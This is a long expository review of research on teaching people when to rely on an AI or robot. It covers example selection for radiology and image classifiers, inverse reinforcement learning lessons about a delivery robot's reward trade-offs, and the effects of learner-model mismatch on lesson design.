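### Radiologists and a collapsed lung

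Folke and colleagues applied the same method to an AI that looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Seven radiology residents and a medical student first made their own diagnosis of each X-ray. They then saw four examples (two the AI got right, a false alarm and a missed case), followed by a heat map of the X-ray in question, and predicted the AI's diagnosis. On average they got six out of eight predictions right. The AI was wrong on half of these X-rays, so a radiologist who diagnosed all eight correctly and assumed the AI always agreed with them would have got four right.

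The study had no comparison group without explanations, so the improvement could have other causes. The heat map also showed the AI's estimated probability of disease at each point, and the AI's diagnosis came from these probabilities, so participants could have read the answer off the map without learning anything from the examples.

Two further rounds compared maps alone with maps and examples. Participants now saw the AI's diagnosis and decided whether they would certify it for similar images. They certified 46 of the 64 correct diagnoses and 25 of the 64 wrong ones. The examples made no reliable difference. For 16 of the 25 wrong diagnoses they certified, participants said one reason was that they agreed with the AI, so they had probably made the same mistake.

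In both experiments, the teacher chose examples separately for each image, with access to the AI's answer. Examples chosen this way can explain that answer but are a poor test of a lesson about when to rely on the AI, because such a lesson has to carry over to new cases. Neither experiment later tested people on images without explanations.

### Similar to a network, different to a person

The learner model in the ResNet-50 experiment used essentially the same network as the AI it was meant to explain. When the AI mistakes a barn for a flagpole, its network has represented the photo as similar to photos of flagpoles. The learner model also treats them as similar, so a few flagpole examples easily lead it to the AI's answer, while a person still sees a barn. The teacher's measure of similarity was therefore likely to differ most from a person's on the images the AI got wrong.

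The same problem affects methods that group cases in an embedding space. In a made-up example, an assistant that looks for traffic lights fails under orange street lamps, which resemble amber signals. The teacher shows the user a failure in an orange-lit tunnel with the verdict "use your own answer", and intends the lesson to cover every photo within a distance of 3 in that space. The user applies the lesson up to the same distance, but judges distance by eye.

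| Photos | Distance in the embedding | Distance to the user | Assistant's error | User's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tunnels with orange lamps | 1 | 1 | 80% | 30% |
| 3 night streets with orange lamps | 2 | 6 | 80% | 30% |
| 3 tunnels with white lamps | 6 | 2 | 5% | 30% |

The embedding groups the photos by colour, but the user groups them by place. Before the lesson, the user always relies on the assistant and gets 55% of the photos wrong. The teacher predicts that the lesson will reduce this to 22%. But the user learns not to rely on the assistant in tunnels, so they overrule it in white-lit tunnels, where it is reliable, and keep relying on it in orange-lit streets, where it is unreliable. The error falls only to 47%. If there were 12 white-lit tunnels instead of three, the lesson would raise the error from 30% to 38%.

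Changing the radius wouldn't solve this, because any radius large enough for the user to include the orange-lit streets also includes the white-lit tunnels. The teacher could add examples of a failure on an orange-lit street and a success in a white-lit tunnel, but would first have to learn from users that these are needed.

The survey by Vafa and colleagues suggests that such mismatches are common. A program that predicted people's generalisations from ready-made embeddings had an AUC of 0.68, no better than predictions based only on whether the answer was right and whether both questions came from the same task. BERT was trained on the same responses but could adjust its representation of the questions to fit them, and it reached 0.81. The two programs also differ in other ways, so the embeddings may not account for the whole gap.

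Measuring which cases people find similar won't help if the AI behaves differently on cases that look the same to everyone. In one of the survey's examples, Llama-2 correctly identified who was playing in which position after a series of swaps in a football match, then failed on a question with almost the same wording. People who had seen the correct answer expected it to get the second question right too, as they reasonably would of a person.

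### Whether current models fail where people would

Whether projection misleads people depends on the AI they are judging, and ChatGPT 3.5 and ResNet-50 are old systems. Research on newer models gives mixed results. *SciPredict* (2026) tested models on predicting the outcomes of scientific experiments. Their accuracy tracked people's difficulty ratings, but not the models' own ratings of difficulty or confidence. A user who expected these models to struggle where people do would have been broadly right. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports a similar match for content moderation dilemmas.

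Other failures are harder to foresee. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam with and without a red herring in the problems. The red herring did the most damage on problems the models rated as easy. Even in the second-easiest quarter, accuracy fell from 67.7% to 53.4%. People might not find the same problems easy, but a user who has watched a model solve a problem may well expect it to cope with the same problem plus an irrelevant detail.

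A designer can check an AI for this by comparing how hard each question is for people with how often the model gets it right, two measures that *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) keeps separate. The first measure has to come from people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that language models are poor at judging what students find difficult, and that larger models tend to agree with one another more than with the students.

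If the two measures are correlated, users' usual expectations will serve them fairly well, and the designer can focus the lesson on the exceptions. If they aren't, users first need to learn that an AI's failure on an easy question doesn't predict failure on hard ones. Telling users this in a sentence may work better than showing them examples, because someone who assumes the AI has a single level of ability will read the examples as evidence of that level. The designer should also test what current users expect, since Dreyfuss and Raux ran their experiments in 2023 and 2024 and people have had much more practice with AI since then.

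## Teaching people to predict what a robot will do

People generalise from a robot's actions as they do from an AI's answers. Someone who has watched a delivery robot drive round a patch of mud may expect it to avoid all mud, although it would drive through if the way round were longer. To predict its route in new places, they have to learn the trade-off behind its choices, here how much extra distance it will drive to avoid mud.

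### Rewards, weights and policies

Researchers usually describe such a robot with a Markov decision process, which lists the states the robot can be in, the actions it can take, how each action changes the state, and the reward for each step. A discount factor often makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest total reward.

The reward is typically a weighted sum of features:

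reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

Each φ records whether a particular event happened in that step, and each w is the value of that event to the robot. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021), a robot gains 26 points for delivering a package, loses 3 for entering a muddy square and loses 1 for every action. Suppose the direct route takes six actions and crosses one muddy square, while a detour around the mud takes eight actions. The direct route earns 26 − 6 − 3 = 17 points and the detour earns 26 − 8 = 18, so the robot takes the detour. If the detour took ten actions, it would earn only 16 points, and the robot would cross the mud.

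A designer could tell people the three numbers, but they would still have to work out the best route. This is harder when there are more features, or when the features are hard to define, such as how aggressively a car drives. Lee and colleagues therefore teach by demonstration, and model the learner as using inverse reinforcement learning, which works out the rewards behind observed behaviour. They assume the learner knows the map, the possible actions and the features, but not the weights. The learner infers weights that would make the robot's route the best one, then uses them to plan the robot's route on a new map.

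### What one detour rules out

A person who sees the robot go round the mud can compare its route with the direct one. Let μ be the list of how often each feature occurs on a route. If the robot chose the better route, its weights must satisfy

w · (μ_shown − μ_alternative) ≥ 0

The route the robot took has one delivery, no mud and eight actions, or (1, 0, 8). The direct route has (1, 1, 6). The difference is (0, −1, 2), so the condition becomes 2 × (weight of an action) ≥ (weight of mud). With −1 for an action, the weight of mud must be −2 or lower, so a muddy square is penalized at least as much as two actions.

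This comparison rules out half of all possible weights, because reversing the signs of any weights that strictly satisfy the condition gives weights that fail it. The remaining weights form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Comparing the route with several alternatives gives several half-spaces. Their overlap is the demonstration's behaviour equivalence class, the set of all weights under which the demonstrated route would still be the best.

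Further demonstrations can narrow the range of possible penalties for mud from above and below. In the table, the person already assumes that every action carries some penalty. Doubling all the weights wouldn't change any decision, so only their ratio matters. If the weights of mud and actions are the two axes of a graph, each ratio corresponds to a direction, and the last column gives the share of possible directions that remain.

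| What the robot does | Cost of a muddy square, in actions | Weights still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 2 extra actions to avoid one muddy square | at least 2 | 15% |
| Crosses one muddy square to save 4 actions | 2 to 4 | 7% |
| Takes 8 extra actions to avoid three muddy squares | 2.67 to 4 | 4% |
| Crosses three muddy squares to save 10 actions | 2.67 to 3.33 | 2% |

The last two demonstrations alone would lead a person to the same range as all four, so a teacher who wants the shortest lesson should leave out the first two. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) automates this choice. Its program lists every condition that the robot's policy places on the weights and drops those that follow from the others. It then repeatedly adds the demonstration that covers the most remaining conditions, a greedy approximation for minimum set cover.

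In a test of the program on 20 random grids with eight features, a simulated learner saw about 17 demonstrated steps per grid and then chose the wrong action in fewer than 1% of squares. An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes stopped after five to eight steps because it estimated the remaining uncertainty incorrectly, and its learner chose the wrong action in at least 18% of squares.

The robots in these studies always demonstrate a route they would actually take, while human teachers exaggerate. In an experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, people who had to show a partner which coloured tiles were safe went out of their way to visit safe tiles and sometimes looped back over them, while people who were just doing the task took efficient routes. A program that used inverse reinforcement learning recovered the rewards better from the exaggerated routes. The experiment did not test these routes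 on human learners, though, and someone who took the loops literally might expect a robot to drive in loops too.

### When the most informative demonstrations are too hard

The last two demonstrations in the table resemble the borderline photos in the classical theory. An ideal learner learns the most from them, but a person has to count squares and compare totals to learn anything.

Lee and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 54 people and three simple games, including the delivery robot. They disguised the mud and other objects as coloured shapes so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about them. Participants watched two or three demonstrations per game and then predicted the best route on six new maps. They got 67% right after the least informative demonstrations, 65% after moderately informative ones and 61% after the most informative. These differences were not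 significant, but the learner model predicts the opposite order. Participants also rated the most informative demonstrations as the least informative.

In a second study, 108 people saw five demonstrations per game. One group saw them from easiest to hardest, one from hardest to easiest, and one saw only difficult demonstrations. Overall, the three groups did equally well. On the hardest tests, people who had seen only difficult demonstrations got 46% right, compared with 34% for those who had started with the easiest (p = 0.05). This may be because the difficult demonstrations looked more like the tests.

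The appearance of the maps mattered more. Half of the participants saw uncluttered maps that changed as little as possible from one demonstration to the next, so that a new muddy square stood out as the reason for a new route. They got 45% of the hardest tests right, compared with 31% for people who saw cluttered maps that changed more. The learner model doesn't account for this difference, because clutter that doesn't affect the route carries no information about the weights.

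The model did predict which tests people would find hard. It counts a test as easy if many weights lead to the right route, and hard if only a narrow range does. Across both studies, participants got 89% of the easy tests right, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones. This is weak evidence that people infer weights, because someone who had learned nothing and always predicted the shortest sensible route would probably also do better on tests where most weights give the same answer.

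No group in the second study averaged more than 50% on the hard tests, even though the five demonstrations should have contained all the information an exact learner needs.

### Differences too small to notice

An exact learner rules out a set of weights as soon as the best route under those weights differs at all from the one shown. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, show that examples chosen for such a learner can suit people badly. They taught the driving style of a simulated car, which depended on five weights for features such as closeness to other cars and acceleration. For an exact learner, their program chose just one example, because every other set of weights it considered would have produced a slightly different path in that situation, but the differences were too small for people to see.

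Huang and colleagues therefore tried several approximate learner models. In the one that worked best, the learner drops a set of weights only if the path those weights produce would be visibly far from the one shown. People taught with this model were better at recognising the car's driving style in new situations than those taught with the exact learner model (p = 0.025). But the researchers had picked the best of five approximate models before making this comparison, and most of the others did little better than the exact one. People taught with the best model also did not do significantly better than those shown randomly chosen examples (p = 0.23).

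In most kinds of traffic situation, the car could do one of two things, such as merge in front of another car or behind it. Participants who had seen it do only one of them tended to think it always would, and they did worse than participants who had seen neither. A learner who weighed up rewards would know that the choice depends on the other car's position and speed.

Huang and colleagues then added examples so that the lesson covered every manoeuvre. With these additions, the examples chosen by the best model did better than random ones (p = 0.049, which would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests). Random examples that also covered every manoeuvre were not significantly better than the original random set.

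### Working out the rewards or copying the actions

People who expect a car to repeat what they last saw it do may not be thinking about rewards. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compares inverse reinforcement learning with imitation learning, in which people predict that the agent will do what it did in the most similar situation they remember. Imitation learning is similar to the exemplar model, with actions in place of category labels.

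A learner who infers rewards benefits from sequences of steps that reveal a trade-off, while one who copies needs examples spread over many situations. In simulations of a navigation game, learners predicted 78% to 100% of test actions correctly from examples chosen for their own kind of learner, and 11% to 22% from examples chosen for the other kind. Random guessing would give 20%.

Lage and colleagues then asked 147 people to predict nine actions after seeing one of these two kinds of summary. Some played the navigation game. Others saw bar charts of six blood measurements and predicted which of two drugs, if any, a program would give. The task came from a simulation of HIV treatment, but the researchers disguised the disease and the drugs.

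| | Navigation game | Drug treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with examples for copying | 38% | 45% |
| Accuracy with examples for inferring rewards | 37% | 33% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 25% |
| People who described copying | 15% | 78% |
| People who described inferring rewards | 27% | one person |

In the treatment task, nearly everyone copied, and the examples chosen for copying worked significantly better. Copying makes sense here because planning requires knowing what each action leads to, and participants did not know how the drugs would change the blood measurements. But the researchers tested only one summary of each kind. The summary for copying also showed 12 separate situations, while the other showed four sequences of three steps, so the copying summary's advantage may partly come from variety.

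In the navigation game, the choice of summary made no difference. Most participants described their approach too vaguely to classify. Among the rest, those who described reasoning about rewards got 66% right, while those who described copying got 27%. The group that reasoned about rewards did equally well with either summary.

Even with suitable examples, people did much worse than the simulated learners. Some considered the wrong features. For instance, they thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told that only the colours of the tiles mattered.

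### Demonstrations that contradict expectations

Lee and colleagues suspected that their 2021 program had judged demonstrations against the wrong alternatives. Standard inverse reinforcement learning creates an alternative by changing one action on the robot's route and then letting the robot continue as usual. This can produce odd routes, such as one that avoids one patch of mud and then goes through the next. A person who has just learned that the robot tries to avoid mud is more likely to expect it to do so along the whole route.

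In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) therefore choose demonstrations that contradict what the learner expects. After each demonstration, the program samples weights that the learner might still believe and works out which route the learner would expect under each. It then shows the demonstration that would rule out as many of these weights as possible. After the first detour in the mud example, the learner may think that crossing mud is as bad as taking five actions and expect the robot to take four extra actions to avoid it. If the robot crosses the mud instead, the learner finds out that crossing mud is no worse than taking four actions.

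The researchers recruited 216 people and also varied whether the lesson introduced the features gradually (mud first, for example, then recharging stations) or all at once. The table shows the share of routes people predicted correctly.

| How the program chose demonstrations | Features | Easy tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard alternatives | all together | 91% | 39% |
| Standard alternatives | gradually | 88% | 35% |
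| Learner's likely expectations | all together | 75% | 42% |
| Learner's likely expectations | gradually | 91% | 45% |

Averaged over the two ways of introducing features, the new method raised accuracy on hard tests from 37% to 44% (p = 0.048) and lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83% (p = 0.002). It had no significant effect overall, and participants reported more mental effort. Only the group introduced to all the features at once did worse on easy tests, which suggests that surprising demonstrations are harmful mainly when people don't yet know which feature to look at. The combination in the last row looks best, but its lead on hard tests could easily be due to chance.

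Lee and colleagues later suggested that the lessons had moved on from the early ideas too quickly. The program updated its estimate of the learner's beliefs as if every demonstration had succeeded, without checking whether it had.

### Testing people during the lesson

Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) added such checks in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*. Their program tracks the learner's beliefs with a particle filter, a large set of guesses about the weights the person has in mind, each with its own likelihood. After a demonstration, guesses that fit it keep their likelihood, and the others lose more of theirs the worse they fit.

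In a simplified example, there are four equally likely guesses about the penalty, measured in actions, that the learner thinks mud carries. The robot first takes two extra actions to avoid a muddy square, which means the penalty is at least two. In a test, the learner then predicts that the robot will cross a muddy square to save two actions, which implies a penalty of two or less. After each step, a guess loses half its likelihood for every action by which it falls outside the implied range.

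| Learner's supposed cost of mud | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After the demonstration | 9% | 18% | 36% | 36% |
| After the wrong answer | 17% | 33% | 33% | 17% |

The demonstration raises the chance that the learner has understood from 50% to 73%, and the wrong answer brings it back to 50%. An exact model would have no guesses left, because none fits both the lesson and the answer. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) also proposes choosing demonstrations based on what the user currently believes about the rewards.

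When someone fails a test, Lee and colleagues' program shows the correct route next to the person's answer, gives a simple demonstration aimed at that mistake and tests them again. If they fail again, it keeps testing and correcting them until they pass.

The researchers recruited 206 people and divided them into three groups. One saw only demonstrations, one also took tests and saw corrections, and one got the full program. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in each group. Everyone then predicted routes on new maps in two games, and the researchers measured regret, which is how much less reward the predicted route would earn than the best one.

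| Lesson | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| Full program | 0.24 |

The full program reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027), mostly in the harder of the two games. This is the clearest success in teaching people a robot's policy. The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the result doesn't show that tracking beliefs caused the improvement. People in both tested groups had also practised predicting routes, which the final test required. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ between the groups, so asking users whether they understood would not have revealed the improvement.

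### Learning from wrong routes

Even after these lessons, people found the harder game difficult. Narayan wondered whether they also needed to see what the robot would not do. In mathematics teaching, students who explain and correct a wrong solution often do better on a later test, even if they do no better right after the lesson.

Narayan used demonstrations, tests and corrections from Lee and colleagues' work and varied only the tests given during the lesson. A control group of 14 people predicted the robot's route. Another 13 also explained their prediction in writing. The remaining 12 saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the right one.

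The wrong routes came from mistakes that earlier participants had made. On one map, for example, many people had sent the robot through the mud when it should have gone round, as if the penalty for mud were smaller than the penalty for two actions. All 39 took a test straight after the lesson, and 30 returned 24 to 36 hours later for another test.

None of Narayan's six hypotheses held up:

| Expected benefit or cost of wrong examples | Result |
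|---|---|
| More correct routes | p = 0.53 at once, 0.87 after the delay |
| Less regret | p = 0.70 at once, 0.93 after the delay |
| Better retention of correct routes | p = 0.59 |
| Better retention, measured by regret | p = 0.23 |
| Higher ratings of improved understanding | p = 0.25 |
| More mental effort | p = 0.35 |

Narayan nevertheless sees signs of better retention. The control group gave fewer correct routes on the delayed test than on the first one, while the other two groups gave more. But even if the new methods had no effect, the control group would have the worst change about one time in three.

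The groups were also too small to detect anything but a very large benefit. Only 12 people from the control group, eight who had explained their predictions and ten who had corrected wrong routes took the delayed test. With 12 people in one group and eight in another, the groups' average changes have to differ by about one standard deviation to be statistically significant. With 40 in each, a difference less than half that size would be enough. Narayan estimates that a study would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

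Dropouts may also have distorted the trend. Five of the 13 people who had only explained their predictions did not return, compared with two in each of the other groups. If those five had found the lesson hardest, the results from the eight who returned would make the method look better than it is. The results therefore neither establish nor rule out that wrong examples or written explanations improve retention.

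### Do people really infer the weights?

The written explanations are rare evidence of how people reason during such a lesson. Two coders sorted 363 explanations from 25 people by kind and agreed on 78% of those they both read. Narayan then classified each person by their most frequent kind of explanation.

| Main kind of explanation | People |
|---|---|
| Rewards, costs and trade-offs | 15 |
| Restating the task or its rules | 4 |
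| How confused or confident they felt | 3 |
| Copying earlier demonstrations | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

Narayan takes this as support for modelling people with inverse reinforcement learning. It supports one part of the model, that many people think about what the robot gains and loses. One participant wrote that a detour to a recharging station was "not worth it" because of the extra distance.

But the model also assumes that people draw the right conclusion from each demonstration and then plan correctly, and the explanations can't confirm either. Someone who writes that the robot dislikes mud is reasoning about rewards even if they don't know how many extra actions the robot will take to avoid it. Ten of the 25 mainly gave other kinds of explanation. Asking people to justify every prediction may itself make them think about trade-offs, and the control group wasn't asked to, so there are no explanations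 from that group to compare.

People who reasoned about rewards generally predicted the robot better than those who didn't. The evidence is weak because each of the other categories had only one to four people, and good reasoners might have done well after any kind of lesson.

The task also affects how people reason. When participants in the 2021 studies by Lee and colleagues had seen two or three demonstrations per game, 32% of the comments they volunteered about their thinking were about rewards. When they had seen five, 68% were. Some people switched between inferring rewards and copying within the same session. The researchers note that their tutorials named the features that earned or lost points, which may have encouraged people to think about rewards. Almost nobody thought about rewards in the drug task, where planning was impossible.

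People's predictions on carefully chosen maps would be better evidence than their comments. Suppose people see the robot take two extra actions to avoid a muddy square, then drive through one to save four actions on a map that looks very different. They are then tested on a map that looks almost exactly like the first, but where avoiding the mud takes four extra actions. Someone who copies the most similar example will predict a detour, while someone who has worked out how many extra actions the robot will take to avoid mud will predict that it drives through.

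## When the teacher is wrong about the learner

Two people can watch the same robot and expect different routes, because one assumes it will repeat the most similar demonstration and the other infers what it is rewarded for. A lesson designed for one may not work for the other. Such a mismatch between the learner model and the real learner is called misspecification. No model describes people exactly, so designers need to know which mismatches do the most damage and how to limit that damage.

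### A lesson that is worse than random examples

In the blurred-photo example, the correct cut-off is 0.6. Anna puts hers halfway between the blurriest success and the sharpest failure she has seen, and Ben puts his at the blurriest success. A teacher who thinks everyone learns like Anna, and who prefers clear cases, might show a success at 0.2 and a failure at 1.

The table gives the share of photos on which each of them would then decide wrongly whether to rely on the assistant, assuming photos are equally common at every level of blur. When a random pair contains no success, Ben never relies on the assistant. Anna assumes a success at 0 if the pair has no success, and a failure at 1 if it has no failure.

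| Photos shown | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 1 | 0% | 40% |
| Two random photos | 12% | 31% |
| 0.59 and 0.61 | 0% | 1% |

The pair at 0.2 and 1 is perfect for Anna, but Ben would learn more from two random photos. The borderline pair suits them both. When several sets score equally under the learner model, the teacher can pick the one that does the least harm if the model is wrong. But the borderline pair isn't safe for people who compare cases from memory, as the line experiment by Patil and colleagues showed.

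### Small mistakes and large ones

*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much harm different mistakes about the learner can do. In its model, the learner gives every rule a score and multiplies it by 1 − η whenever an example contradicts the rule. She then picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its score. The learning rate η is at most 1, and at 1 she drops a rule after a single contradiction, as in the classical theory.

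Mistakes about the learner's starting scores do limited harm. If the teacher's estimate of each score is at most 20% too high or too low, and the teacher aims for an error of ε, the learner's real error is at most ε × 1.2/0.8. With a target of 5%, her error is at most 7.5%. This fits the simulations by Mozannar and colleagues, in which not knowing the prior reliance rule made results only half a point worse.

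No such limit exists for mistakes about the learning rate, η. Suppose a user is at first equally likely to pick a right rule and a wrong one, and every example contradicts the wrong one. If η is 0.9, two examples raise the chance that she picks the right rule to 99%. If η is really 0.2, the chance is only 61% after two examples, and she needs 21 to reach 99%. The opposite mistake would show a quick learner 21 examples when two were enough. Devidze and colleagues prove that for a mistake of any size in η, there are tasks where the learner ends up wrong at least half the time.

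In one set of simulations, teaching failed mainly because the teacher stopped too early, and the choice of examples mattered less. The researchers therefore suggest teaching until tests show that the learner has made enough progress. A designer can test the learner with a few new photos at the end of a lesson.

The teacher may also be wrong about which cases are alike. Devidze and colleagues prove a limit on the harm when the teacher represents each case slightly wrongly. If η is 0.5, the limit doubles with every label that the error could flip. The limit is also very loose. They simulated learners with 67 equally likely rules for telling butterflies from moths. If the teacher misjudged the error rate of some of these rules by one percentage point, the guarantee would still allow the learner to be wrong 67% of the time. The simulated lessons worked much better than this worst case, but the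 researchers had shifted each image in a random direction, whereas a network that groups photos by colour when people group them by place makes errors in a consistent direction.

A designer may have tested the AI on only some of the cases. If those cases are a random sample, the learner's error stays low, but the lesson may need more examples. In one illustration, two cases near the boundary are enough to teach the rule, but the teacher needs six if the sample misses them.

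### Testing a learner whose rules are unknown

In *Teaching a black-box learner* (2019), Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues consider a teacher who doesn't know which rules the learner might hold. A small version of their example has six photos and three measures. On each measure, zero marks the point where the assistant stops being reliable.

| Photo | Blur | Darkness | Clutter | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
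| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | unreliable |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | unreliable |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | unreliable |
| D | −1 | −2 | −3 | reliable |
| E | −2 | −1 | −3 | reliable |
| F | −2 | −3 | −1 | reliable |

A user who judges photos only by blur needs to see A and D, the two closest to zero on that measure. One who goes by darkness needs B and E, and one who goes by clutter needs C and F. If the teacher doesn't know which measure the user looks at, a fixed lesson has to include all six. Without photo A, for example, a user who looks at blur could put the cut-off at 1.5 and rely on the assistant for A. With 50 measures, the lesson grows from two photos to all 100 in the pool. In general, Dasgupta and colleagues show that a teacher who never tests such a learner can do no better than show random examples.

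Their alternative is to teach in rounds. After each round, the teacher checks the learner's answer to every case in the pool and gives more weight to the cases the learner got wrong. The more often the learner gets a case wrong, the more likely it is to become the next example. The expected number of examples is at most

(1 + t · log₂(2m)) · ln(N/δ)

where t is the size of the best teaching set for this learner, m is the number of cases in the pool, N is the number of rules the learner might hold, and δ is the accepted chance of needing more rounds than the theory allows.

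For a user who looks at one measure, t is 2 and N is m + 1. With δ at 5%, the limit is 361 examples for a pool of 10,000 photos. For a pool of 100, the limit is 124, more than the whole pool, so the guarantee is worthless. The method can need far fewer examples than the guarantee allows. In one test with a support vector machine, 19 of 4,000 cases taught the program almost as well as the full set.

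The drawback is that the method requires a lot of testing, and Dasgupta and colleagues consider it better suited to machines than to people. Some of that testing is unavoidable. If the user might believe that the assistant fails on a single odd photo, the teacher has to show the user every photo, or test them on it, to find out.

With people, a few test questions can still help if the teacher has some idea of what to look for. Suppose Anna and Ben have both seen the photos at 0.2 and 1, and the teacher asks what they would do with a photo at 0.4. Anna would rely on the assistant and Ben wouldn't, so the teacher can show Ben a success at 0.6 and skip it for Anna, whose cut-off is already right. Adapting a lesson is worth the effort when users need different examples and a few answers can show who needs which. In the image-teaching study by Johns and colleagues, test scores were nine points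 higher when the same selection formula used people's answers.

Researchers have applied the same idea to other learners. In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017), Liu, Dai and colleagues study a teacher and a learner who use different features. Their teacher sets exams to estimate what the learner knows, and they prove that the learner then improves faster than it would without a teacher. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the teacher tests the learner at regular intervals, then picks the demonstration where the learner's own behaviour would fall furthest short in expected reward.

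### One lesson for a mixed group

A company that trains hundreds of employees may have to give them all the same lesson. In *No Learner Left Behind*, Zhu, Liu and Lopes (2017) look for the smallest set of examples that keeps even the worst learner's error below a chosen limit.

They begin with ridge regression, the way of fitting a line that pulls its estimates towards zero. If one student's pull has strength 1 and another's has strength 2, no finite set of examples teaches both of them exactly the right slope. The teacher has to accept an error e. If x can be at most 1, the number of examples is

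(λ_max − λ_min) · |slope| / (2e) − (λ_max + λ_min)/2, rounded up, and at least 1

where λ_max and λ_min are the strongest and weakest pulls in the class. For a slope of 1, the two students need four examples if e is 0.1 and 49 if it is 0.01. Either student alone would need just one.

The number of students doesn't appear in the formula, because a lesson that works for the two extremes also works for everyone in between. The same holds for students who start with different guesses about a quantity and revise them. Suppose an AI translator makes 30 errors in a typical long document. Users' first guesses range from 10 to 50, and each user gives that guess as much weight as ten documents. To bring every user's estimate within five of the true number, the teacher has to show 30 typical documents, however many users there are.

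Zhu, Liu and Lopes show that splitting a class can greatly reduce the total number of examples needed. Here, four groups with similar first guesses would need only one document each, but that document would have to be extreme enough to cancel out the group's first guess. Users who guessed between 10 and 20 would need one with 180 errors, and those who guessed between 40 and 50 would need one with minus 120. With typical documents, the two outer groups would still need 30 each and the two inner groups would need ten each, so splitting the class would save time only for the inner groups.

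### Teachers who see the cases differently

Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, tested what happens when teacher and learner disagree about which cases are alike. They gave 480 people a grid of blank cells or of stick-figure dinosaurs. A program labelled one example of each class, and participants had to label the rest. The program chose the example closest to the centre of each class on its own copy of the grid, which the researchers had shuffled to varying degrees. Participants generally did better the more the program's grid resembled theirs.

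The researchers also estimated how this similarity trades off against the teacher's accuracy. A teacher with no errors and a similarity score of 0.3 did about as well as one with 40% of the labels wrong and a score of 0.8. However, the researchers simulated the errors afterwards by changing the right answers and marking the same responses again, so no participant learned from a wrong label. Real errors might also have confused participants or made them distrust the teacher.

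Similarity predicted the results less well when each class was a column of the grid. For the blank cells, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was 0.59 across six levels of similarity, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). Participants often labelled these grids in tiled patterns, but the program expected them to copy the label of the nearest example. A shared view of the cases therefore doesn't help much if the teacher is wrong about how people generalise.

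In simulations, Sucholutsky and colleagues let the teacher choose the examples that would work best on average for a whole class. Accuracy was high with one student, fell quickly as the class grew, and then levelled off. This agrees with the results of Zhu, Liu and Lopes, because adding students also made these classes more diverse. Matching students to teachers who saw the cases in a similar way helped little. In one kind of simulated school, matched students got 38% of answers right, compared with 37% when everyone had the most accurate teacher. The best possible matching would have reached 43%.

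### What people assume about the choice of examples

What people learn from an example also depends on how they think it was chosen. Suppose an assistant fails on a photo of a wet tunnel, and the user is considering two rules. Under the broad rule, it fails on all 20 tunnels in the pool, and under the narrow rule, it fails only on the five wet ones. If someone picked the photo at random from the whole pool and then checked the result, the failure fits both rules equally well. If someone picked it at random from the assistant's failures, a wet tunnel is four times as likely under the narrow rule, because it is one of five possible photos rather than one of 20. Three photos picked this way favour the narrow rule by 64 to 1.

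Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, call these two assumptions weak and strong sampling. They add a third, pedagogical sampling, in which a helpful teacher picks the examples and the learner knows it:

P(teacher shows d | h) ∝ P(learner believes h | d)^α

P(learner believes h | d) ∝ P(teacher shows d | h) · P(h)

Here h is a rule and d is a set of examples. The teacher favours examples that would convince the learner of the rule, and the learner infers which rule would have led a helpful teacher to pick them. If α is 0, the teacher picks at random from all the examples that fit the rule. Each equation depends on the other, so the researchers solve them by alternating between them until the answers stop changing.

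In a test of the model, 73 students had to guess the position of a hidden rectangle from a few points. Students who believed that a teacher had picked two points inside the rectangle tended to draw it with those points in its corners, while students who had picked the points themselves didn't. The model predicted less accurately when one point was inside and one outside, because only students who had first practised as teachers put the inside point near a corner.

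In a second experiment, 84 people saw three lines of different lengths and judged which other lengths belonged to the same category. Some saw lines that an earlier participant had picked to teach the category, and others saw lines that the researchers had drawn at random. The researchers independently varied whether they told people that a teacher had picked the lines. People who believed this accepted a narrower range of lengths, even when they saw the same lines as people who didn't (p < 0.005). The range was narrowest among people who saw random lines but thought a teacher had picked them.

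### Five failures in ten examples

Lessons about an AI's weaknesses usually contain a far higher share of failures than normal use. Suppose an assistant is wrong 5% of the time and a lesson shows five failures and five successes. A random sample of ten answers would contain five or more failures only about once in 16,000 times. But a user who doesn't know how the designer chose the examples may think they were picked at random.

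| What the user assumes | Estimated error rate after the lesson |
|---|---|
| Fair sample, no earlier idea of the error rate | 50% |
| Fair sample, earlier estimate of 5% based on 20 cases | 20% |
| Fair sample, earlier estimate of 5% based on 100 cases | 9% |
| The designer decided to show five failures, and the real rate is 5% | 5% |

In the first row, the user's estimate is ten times too high. If she is right 80% of the time on her own, she will overrule an assistant that is right 95% of the time.

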